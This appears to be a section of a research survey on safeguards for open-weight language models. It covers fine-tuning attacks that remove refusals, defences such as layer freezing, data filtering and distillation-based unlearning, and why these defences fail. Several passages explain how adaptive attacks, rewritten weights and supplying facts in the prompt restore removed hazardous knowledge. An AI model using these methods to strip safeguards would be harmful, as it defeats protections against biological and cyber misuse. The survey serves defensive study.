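Some developers try to build safety training that outlasts later fine-tuning. They have to finish before releasing the weights, after which an attacker can train the model for as long as they like. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen such defences in *A Few Steps Further* and found two broad strategies. Anchoring is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction allows that learning but is meant to make the model's general ability collapse at the same time.

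They reduce the fifteen training objectives to four templates. Each template starts with an ordinary loss, which rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and doing well on harmless ones, and adds something to it.

| Template | What the developer trains for | Where the protection can run out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Safe behaviour after the worst small change to the weights or activations | Beyond the size of change covered | Vaccine, VAA |
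| Information removal | Activations on harmful text that carry little useful information | When training builds new activations | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | A good outcome after a short simulated attack | Beyond the simulated attack | Booster, TAR, CTRAP |
| Coupling | A link between learning harmful answers and losing general ability | When training breaks the link | SEAM, SDD |

With θ for the weights, the loss for the first template is

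max over δ of L(θ + δ) + λLc(θ)

where L is the ordinary loss, δ is any change within a chosen limit, Lc measures general ability and λ sets its importance. Suppose the limit is a change of size 1, and each later training step moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction. The model leaves the protected region after 100 steps, and nothing in the loss says what should happen next. Look-ahead defences use

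L(θ) + λR(θ′)

where θ′ is the result of the simulated attack and R penalises an unwanted outcome. They have the same gap, because R only covers the attack that the developer simulated.

To see whether this matters in practice, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to someone making a harmful request.

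All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, but the smallest increase was only 0.022, so the defences were not all equally weak. They made practically no difference on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and an undefended model finished at 0.528. With the Vaccine defence, Llama 2's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while its general ability improved. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over about the same part of training as in the undefended model.

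The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defended model answered only 42.5% of general test questions correctly at release, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one. VAA did not protect the other models in the same way. On Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while accuracy on general questions dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, roughly what guessing would give, so the model would be of little use to an attacker. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness reached 0.521 and accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%.

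Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting once, used one harmful dataset and tested none of the information-removal defences. The attack also lasted only three epochs, so VAA might have failed on Zephyr if it had continued. Their results still show that a defence's score after a short attack poorly predicts its score after a longer one.

### Tests across 21 models

Attackers can vary more than the length of training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Two used harmless training data, six used harmful data, and one altered the model's activations but not its weights. For each pair of model and method, they searched 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search can select models that comply with everything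 but are too damaged to be useful. When they removed the limit, one Qwen model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models, including five versions of Llama 3 with published defences, had at least one result above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 harmfulness scale that Zloczower and colleagues used. One defence, TAR, reduced the worst result by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format. Another defence, CRL, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference against deliberate attacks, which averaged 0.85 with or without it. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size did not seem to help.

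Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After they tuned Booster's settings for this attack, it lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Neither model resisted the full-strength attack. Such defences could help a company worried about a few bad examples in a customer's data, even if they can't stop someone determined to remove the safeguards.

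Both studies tested models that had been taught to refuse, so they provide little evidence about models that never learned the dangerous material, such as those trained on filtered data.

### Protecting the layers where refusal is found

If researchers can find the layers that produce refusals, a more targeted defence might be to freeze those layers during fine-tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested this on six models from four families. They first removed each model's refusals by fine-tuning it on up to 100 harmful examples. A linear probe on the damaged models' activations could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The same requests were almost as separable in base models that had never had safety training, so this is limited evidence that the safety training survived.

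They then ran the damaged model and the original side by side, and replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the original's at every token. Refusals came back once the replaced layer was deep enough in the network, at about layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The later layers had also changed during the attack, but they still produced refusals when given the original model's activations. The layers up to that point therefore looked like the ones to protect.

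Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack. The model refused at most 1% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% originally. When they repeated the side-by-side test, refusals returned only at layer 27 or 28. The damage had moved to layers that the first attack had not relied on. The other five models also refused almost nothing after the same treatment. Freezing the layers named in an earlier study of this defence worked no better than freezing the same number of other layers.

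The likely reason is that a refusal depends on every step from the request to the reply. Even if frozen early layers still mark a request as harmful, training can teach the later layers to answer it. The side-by-side test finds a place where restoring the activations is enough to repair the model, but it doesn't show that damage must pass through that place.

Freezing did have some benefits. With 100 harmful examples, a separate safety classifier rated fewer answers as unsafe in all six models. For OLMo-2-13B, the share fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%, depending on the run. Many of the remaining answers included a legal or ethical warning instead of a refusal. Freezing also preserved refusals when there were very few harmful examples. Llama still refused normally after ten examples, but not after 25. When 5% of a mixed dataset was harmful, Llama refused between 74% and 92% of harmful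 requests and still learned its intended task. When 15% was harmful, it refused no more than 14% of them.

A second defence repaired the model after the attack by removing the two largest components of the change in its weights. This restored refusals to between 76% and 100% in four models. But on Llama, training for eight epochs instead of three reduced the repaired model's refusals to 35% of the original rate. An attack designed with the repair in mind reduced them to zero.

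Lee and colleagues draw five checks from these failures, for anyone who wants to base a defence on where a behaviour seems to be located:

1. Test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Both freezing and the repair fell to zero refusals under this test.
2. Report results over a range of attack strengths. Freezing would look excellent at five harmful examples and useless at 100.
3. Measure how the model treats harmless requests. One repair brought refusals of harmful requests to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of the harmless ones.
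4. Compare the defence with an untargeted change of the same size. One repair filtered the weight change using directions linked to safety training. Against attackers who knew about it, simply shrinking the whole change worked just as well.
5. Give the defender some way to tell when the defence has failed. A detector based on the pattern of weight changes caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

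## Removing a capability during pretraining or by distillation

Further training brings a capability back quickly when most of it is still in the weights. A developer can try to prevent this by never letting the capability form, by confining it to certain parameters and then deleting them, or by training a new model to imitate one that has unlearned it. These methods cost more than adding a safeguard to a finished model. Their effects also last longer in most tests, though researchers disagree about how much of this is because the knowledge is missing.

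### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues' filter can work in two stages. They first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biothreats. A word search flags documents that contain at least two of these terms. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then selects which flagged documents to remove. Because the classifier runs only on flagged documents, it used less than 1% as much compute as training the language model on the filtered data.

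Their stronger filter skipped the classifier and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more instructional and specialised text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

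The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. This surprised O'Brien and colleagues, who came to think developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. Removing so much text, including a lot that was harmless, could still have some side effects that standard tests don't detect.

To measure recovery, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. Filtering held up better against fine-tuning, but circuit breaking did better against some attacks that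 did not change the weights. Combining the two gave the best results overall.

An attack of ten thousand steps is long by the standards of this research, but it is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the compute is affordable but expect suitable training data to be harder to get. They point out that the documents and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce. That sum includes writing expert questions, so the training text alone probably cost less.

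Filtering pretraining data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a model cannot produce them without being trained on those documents. A model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

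### Finer filters and larger models

A document filter has to keep or discard each document whole. If a footballer's biography includes a paragraph about knee surgery, a filter for medical text must either discard the biography or keep the surgery paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They either let the model read the medical tokens without training it to predict them, or replace those tokens with a placeholder.

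Researchers tried to remove medical ability while keeping biology by filtering the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens damaged biology less than filtering whole documents. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It was also ten times as resistant to adversarial fine-tuning as a model that had gone through unlearning.

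Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. For medicine, this contradicts the worry that filtering leaves a model knowing too little about a dangerous subject to recognise requests it should refuse.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in this study, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same with protein models. These models learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts missing words. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, but hardly changed their predictions for other proteins.

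Fine-tuning on the removed proteins closed the gap. For the largest model, this took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) and cost $47 to $79. Pretraining that model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so recovery took less than half a percent of the pretraining compute. Larger models needed more compute to recover. The test was also severe, because the fine-tuning data came from the same protein families that the filter had removed.

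### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Filters make mistakes in both directions. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' filter at 44%, meaning that most of what it flagged was harmless. Missed documents are a more serious problem, because a model may learn a good deal from a few of them. Shilov and colleagues therefore let the model read everything but control where it stores the unwanted subject. Their method, selective gradient masking, has these steps:

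1. Reserve a few parameters in every layer for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment, these belonged to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units.
2. For text labelled as belonging to the subject, compute the gradients as usual, then set them to zero for all the other parameters. Only the reserved ones change.
3. For text labelled as safe, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
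4. For text with no clear label, train normally.
5. After pretraining, set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method differs most from filtering in how it handles unlabelled text. Once the reserved parameters have become good at the unwanted subject, an unlabelled passage about it changes them much more than it changes the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other parameters. The leak was smaller in larger models, but they tested this only in models with up to 64 million parameters.

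A more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. At the same level of general ability, the method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering out the biology articles did, and more than a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. However, the model learned everything else more slowly, as if it had lost 5% to 6% of its training compute.

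Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models until they predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. This took 350 steps after gradient masking, 350 after strict filtering, 325 after ordinary filtering and only 50 after unlearning with RMU. The 350 steps contained 92 million tokens of biology, compared with about 137 million in the whole Wikipedia dataset, so relearning was close to learning the subject for the first time. Gradient masking did not make recovery slower than strict filtering did, so its advantage is that it copes better with bad labels and preserves more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

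The same training run also yields two models, one with the reserved parameters and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops this idea by adding a small module for each sensitive subject beside every MLP layer. A developer could give vetted researchers a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. During training, text on a sensitive subject always updates that subject's module but updates the shared parameters only with a chosen probability. Raising that probability makes the full model more competent in the subject but also leaves more knowledge of the subject in the model after the developer removes the module.

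### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

Even a careful filter leaves related material from which a model can piece together some of the missing subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. The most medical quarter of the removed text became the forget set, and they took one step of gradient ascent on it after every 50 ordinary pretraining steps.

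Gradient ascent on a finished model often ruins its other abilities, but here 50 steps of ordinary training follow each suppression step and can repair the damage. The loss on general text was only 0.01 to 0.04 higher than in a model with no filtering, depending on model size. The loss on correct answers to biology questions rose more, by 0.59 at the largest size, compared with 0.44 after filtering alone and 1.13 after filtering followed by RMU.

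To measure recovery, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
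| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the amounts are still tiny. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.010% of the model's pretraining tokens.

The filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, about the length of one novel, which is far too little text to learn medicine from. It was probably learning how PubMed papers are written, since the unfiltered model had no such practice before the comparison. Part of DETER's advantage may therefore be the time needed to undo the suppression of a writing style. On medical exam questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the DETER model scored below the document-filtered model throughout a longer attack, but by the end it did no worse than the token-filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so the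 variation between runs is unknown.

One of their side experiments shows that a very high loss on the unwanted subject at release is a poor sign of how long the suppression will last. Most training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients and use them to set the next update. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for pretraining and suppression. When pretraining and suppression shared one set, the model looked far more ignorant of medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra ignorance disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. In the smallest model, sharing also raised the loss on biology text by 25.60, compared with 0.57 with separate averages.

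### Distilling an unlearned model

All of these methods require the developer to choose what to exclude before pretraining. Developers can act after pretraining by using distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first used distillation to show why ordinary unlearning is fragile.

Researchers trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. The English-only model stood in for a model that had perfectly unlearned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. A third model, starting from random weights, learned to copy the same outputs.

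Next they fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The results were similar when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. Unlearning methods that adjust a model's outputs can hardly do better than match the ideal outputs exactly, and even that left the skill easy to recover.

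This is probably because the same weights support many behaviours, so a change just large enough to alter the outputs leaves most of the underlying structure in place. A student with random weights starts without that structure and learns only from the teacher's outputs, which contain very little Korean if the teacher has unlearned it.

In practice there is no ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues took models unlearned with standard methods and distilled each into a student that started from random weights. Distillation made every unlearning method they tried more resistant to relearning, and some students resisted it almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. Resistance also depended on the quality of the teacher. On the arithmetic task, the RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still had 6.8% on multiplication and division, and its student was less resistant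 than the others.

Training a student from nothing is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. If θ is a weight in the unlearned model and N is random noise, the new starting weight is

(1 − α)θ + αβN

The student's weights don't change when α = 0, and they start out random when α = 1 and β = 1. For α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. Distillation then continues until the student has regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or has trained on the pretraining data once.

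A larger α makes the model more resistant but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter must classify all of it. Weight Distortion, Siddiqui and colleagues' defence for image classifiers, works on a similar principle.

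The results were weaker on a real model. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. UNDO slowed relearning across seven kinds of attack, but the model's score on the general MMLU exam fell by 4.88%, and some other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they stopped the repair too early, because they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

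Damaging the weights can make removal last but doesn't guarantee it, so a developer still has to run relearning tests afterwards. The amount of damage needed probably depends on the model and the skill, and more damage takes more compute to repair. It is therefore doubtful that any method can produce lasting removal in an ordinary network with little compute. The extra compute is easiest to justify when a developer already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, because unlearning the large model first adds little to the total.

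### Does missing information guarantee slow recovery?

The effects of filtering and distillation seem to last because the knowledge is absent rather than hidden. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that absence alone guarantees nothing about the speed of recovery. They ask whether knowing only how much information the released model contains is enough to certify its resistance, which means proving a minimum number of training steps that an attacker would need.

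Their simplest example is a model with a single weight θ, which is also its output. It trains on 99 safe examples, whose correct answer is always 0, and one harmful example, whose correct answer Y is either +1 or −1. The loss is half the squared error. Training starts at θ = 0, and each step moves θ a tenth of the way towards the current answer. If the harmful example comes at position i, counting from 0 to 99, the final weight is

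θ = 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹⁻ⁱ × Y

An attacker then fine-tunes the model on the harmful example, again with a step size of 0.1. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.9 and the loss by 0.81. The attacker succeeds when the loss is at most 0.01. The table uses Y = 1 and adds a case where a filter excludes the harmful example.

| Harmful example | Final weight | Information about Y in the weight | Loss before the attack | Steps to recover |
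|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes first | 0.000003 | Complete | 0.499997 | 19 |
| Comes last | 0.1 | Complete | 0.405 | 18 |
| Excluded | 0 | None | 0.5 | 19 |

When the harmful example comes first, the 99 later steps shrink its effect to almost nothing, but the sign of the weight still reveals Y. This model contains all the information about Y, yet takes exactly as long to recover as one that never saw the example. The model that saw the example last contains the same information but recovers one step sooner, because it has in effect already taken the first step of the attack. One step has no practical importance, but the comparison shows that the amount of information a model contains about Y does not predict even the order of the three recovery times.

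A second example shows that a model can recover in one training step even when its output carries no information about the answer. Suppose the input X is +1 or −1, the correct answer is X, and the model outputs aX. At a = 0 the output is always 0. One gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1, which makes every output correct. The model already had the input it needed and lacked only the connection to the output. A language model that was never trained on text about a dangerous subject is partly similar, since it has learned a lot of neighbouring science and how to read technical text.

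Rosati and colleagues saw some of this in a very small language model that sorts news articles by topic. After unlearning two of the topics, the model took an average of 252 steps to relearn them. A pretrained model that had never been taught to sort news took only 75 steps to learn them, and a model with random weights still hadn't learned them after 1,000. General pretraining evidently accounted for much of the unlearned model's ability to relearn the topics. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the never-taught model was also much worse at the two topics the unlearned model had kept.

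Recovery speed also depends on how the weights represent a function. Two sets of weights can give identical outputs for every input and still respond differently to the same training step. Replacing one set with the other neither adds nor removes information, but it can speed up or slow down recovery. A certificate based only on information would therefore have to hold for the version that recovers the capability fastest, among those an attacker could reach.

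### How far the challenge reaches

Rosati and colleagues tested this on O'Brien and colleagues' models. They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on 1,173 questions from WMDP-Bio and tested them on 100 others. They also made a rewritten version of each model, to speed up the filtered one and slow down the unfiltered one. The table gives averages over three runs of 293 updates each, except in the first column of figures, which gives the median.

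| Model | Updates to first reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy on training questions (%) | Final accuracy on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 125 | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 225 | 61.5 | 42.7 |

On the training questions, rewriting erased the filtered model's advantage. After the unfiltered model was rewritten, it recovered more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is an artefact of how the weights happened to express the model, and that filtering may add little or nothing.

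The runs don't show whether filtering still gives an advantage. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model finished 6 points behind the ordinary unfiltered one, but with only 100 questions, that gap is about the size of the sampling error. Rosati and colleagues also didn't run a sped-up version of the unfiltered model, which might have restored the gap. That comparison matters if an attacker can pick the fastest version of each model.

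The task was also much narrower than the original. Some of the improvement during fine-tuning could come from habits that suit the test, such as choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues had removed questions that models could guess without reading them, and they attacked with up to 10,000 steps of training on scientific text. An experiment with 293 updates on test questions provides little evidence about the longer attack. It also used plain gradient descent with a single learning rate, and Rosati and colleagues note that other training algorithms would need a separate analysis.

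Rosati and colleagues' mathematical argument survives all of these objections, but it is about certificates, or proven minimum delays. O'Brien and colleagues measured a delay under particular attacks and wrote that better attacks might well do more damage. A measured delay can still be useful to a developer, and Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning can slow an attack in practice. But a developer can't infer from the missing data that every attack will be slow. To support that claim, it would have to test filtered models against the fastest known attacks and prove something about the training process itself.

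### Which developers filter

Filtering has become common. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the developers that had adopted it by late 2025, and Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading laboratories do at least basic filtering. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues still described it as widely used in production models. The biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open were also trained on filtered data, Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open without a large set of viral proteins.

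Developers rarely explain publicly what their filters removed. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biology from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models by reusing filters from GPT-4o, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Anthropic has described using a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the statements available in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how much it had removed or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer filtered its data as strictly as O'Brien and colleagues did.

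This matters because some developers have used filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, as the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) points out. The institute is a British government body, and its researchers worked on the protein study. It judges filtering effective and selective but not necessarily durable.

A developer can test durability directly by attacking its own model before release. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser to look up what it did not know. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high biological risk. This result supported the decision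 to release gpt-oss in 2025, but it is better evidence of the model's overall ability than of the filter's effect, because the researchers had no unfiltered version to compare it with.

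## Recovering removed knowledge or behaviour without changing the weights

A user can supply missing knowledge without retraining a model by pasting the information into the prompt, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss to look up biology it did not know. Models can also recover in two other ways without any change to their weights. A model sometimes returns to its original task halfway through an answer while a researcher is still interfering with its activations, and it can often answer correctly when part of the prompt is damaged.

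### The argument that unlearning is not enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, consider a developer who wants a model to be incapable of some task, such as helping to make a weapon. They set aside unlearning for privacy, which only has to remove someone's data from the model. Their argument has five steps:

1. A model's knowledge includes what is in its prompt and what it can retrieve, as well as what its weights store.
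2. Language models can pick up a new concept or task from a description in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.
3. Unlearning a concept leaves the simpler facts behind it in place, because permitted tasks need them too.
4. A user can therefore describe the removed concept in terms of those simpler facts, and the model can reason about it again.
5. Even perfect unlearning doesn't prevent this. It would produce a model equivalent to one that never saw the material, and that model can still learn from its prompt.

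In one example, a tiger is defined as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer who removes "tiger" has to keep "big" and "striped" because the definition of "zebra" uses them. A user can then restore the concept by defining a new word as "a big, striped cat".

The paper reports no experiments. Shumailov and colleagues accept that models can't do every task from a description alone, so the second step is a matter of degree. A tiger can be defined in one line, but a laboratory technique might need a whole manual.

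### Giving filtered models the missing facts

O'Brien and colleagues tested the argument on their filtered models, which had seen few biothreat documents and so come close to perfect unlearning. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model took the test twice, once without the abstracts (closed book) and once with them (open book).

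The filtered model scored close to random guessing on the closed-book test but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because the best answers draw on both the prompt and the weights.

This strongly supports Shumailov and colleagues' conclusion for facts stated outright in the prompt. But the test was easy, because every abstract contained the answer and nothing misleading. Each question also asked for a single fact, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a model could follow a long procedure it had never learned.

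Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts, but only until the researchers fine-tuned the models as well.

### Unlearning can block the use of context

Shumailov and colleagues claim that no unlearning method can remove knowledge better than never training on it. Circuit breaking and some ordinary unlearning methods are counterexamples when judged by behaviour. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) used six methods to remove knowledge of 5% of the invented TOFU authors from two models, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-8B. They then asked the models about those authors with the correct answer in the prompt.

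All six methods made the models worse at this. On Gemma, scores fell by 15.5% to 100%. RMU, which had done best on the usual tests of forgetting, scored below 0.05 out of 1, and one answer was a string of repeated syllables. This isn't surprising, because RMU scrambles the model's activations on text from the forget set, regardless of who supplies it.

Peng and colleagues regard this as a defect, because they have in mind harmless material such as a user's own records. Their remedy adds a third term to the unlearning loss:

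−λ₁ × (loss on the forget set) + λ₂ × (loss on the retain set) + λ₃ × C

C measures how far the model's answers differ from the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten facts. With this term, the average score across three methods on questions with the answer in the prompt rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. Scores on questions without the answer in the prompt changed by only two or three points.

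A developer removing hazardous knowledge would want to leave this term out. The more closely a method imitates a model that never learned the material, the less it protects against someone who supplies the material in the prompt. Methods that do protect against this work by disrupting the model internally, and further training can often undo the disruption.

### Looking a fact up and working it out

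Deriving an answer from other facts is different from reading it in the prompt. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a fact as deeply unlearned if a given set of inference rules cannot derive it from the facts the model still knows after unlearning. If the rules can derive it, the unlearning was superficial.

Suppose a developer removes the fact that Beth is Ana's grandmother. If the model still knows that Dora is Ana's mother and that Beth is Dora's mother, it can work out the removed fact. To prevent this, the developer has to remove at least one of those two facts as well. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this as tracing a fact backwards to find which of its supporting facts to remove. Removing more of them also removes more knowledge that the developer may want to keep. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this problem with the zebra.

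*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested three language models and six unlearning algorithms with questions that required several steps of reasoning. Facts that the models no longer gave directly could often be recovered through other lines of reasoning, and some were easier to recover with several steps than with one. This doesn't prove that the models derived the facts, since the training may have left them stored in the weights, where indirect questions can still elicit them.

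Models that never learned the facts provide a cleaner test. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models kept most of their ordinary biology knowledge but scored near chance on the closed-book questions, so they were not deriving much. Many of those answers probably come from experiments and can't be worked out by reasoning alone. The models were also small and not trained to follow instructions, and today's leading models reason far better. There is therefore little evidence either way on whether models can derive removed technical knowledge, though there is strong evidence that they can look up missing facts.

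### Correcting course during an answer

Activation steering changes what a model writes by adding a chosen direction to its residual stream at every token. A developer could use it to suppress an unwanted behaviour without retraining, so it matters whether the effect lasts for a whole answer.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. They adjusted the steering strength until an automated judge gave first attempts an average score of about 30 out of 100. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still included an irrelevant law of optics because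 the steering had continued throughout.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, improved in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. Since the study tested only one large model, the difference could be due to its size, design or training. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so the figures leave out any recoveries without one.

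McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features inside the model that responded differently to answers that matched their questions than to shuffled answers. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features evidently contribute, but most restarts happened without them. About half were more active when the answer was on topic, and ablating either half reduced recoveries, so the features are not simply detectors of off-topic text.

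Off-topic words in an answer can be enough to make a model restart it, without the model detecting that someone has altered its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of Llama the opening of an off-topic answer as if it had written that text itself. The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered copy's restarts led to a better answer, compared with about 50% under steering.

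It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a restart. On a separate relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 with nothing before it and 30.4 after a clean, on-topic passage. Text after the model's own corrections scored 54.5. Having relevant words to continue from explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from something in the activations.

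After fine-tuning on examples of self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped did not rise. Telling the larger model to watch for drifting off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%.

McKenzie and colleagues note that this resistance could protect a model from an attacker who manipulates its activations, but could also weaken steering that a developer uses for safety. They steered only towards irrelevant topics, so nobody yet knows whether a model steered away from harmful content would return to it. Even a 3.8% recovery rate would matter for a safeguard that has to work almost every time.

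### Answering from a damaged prompt

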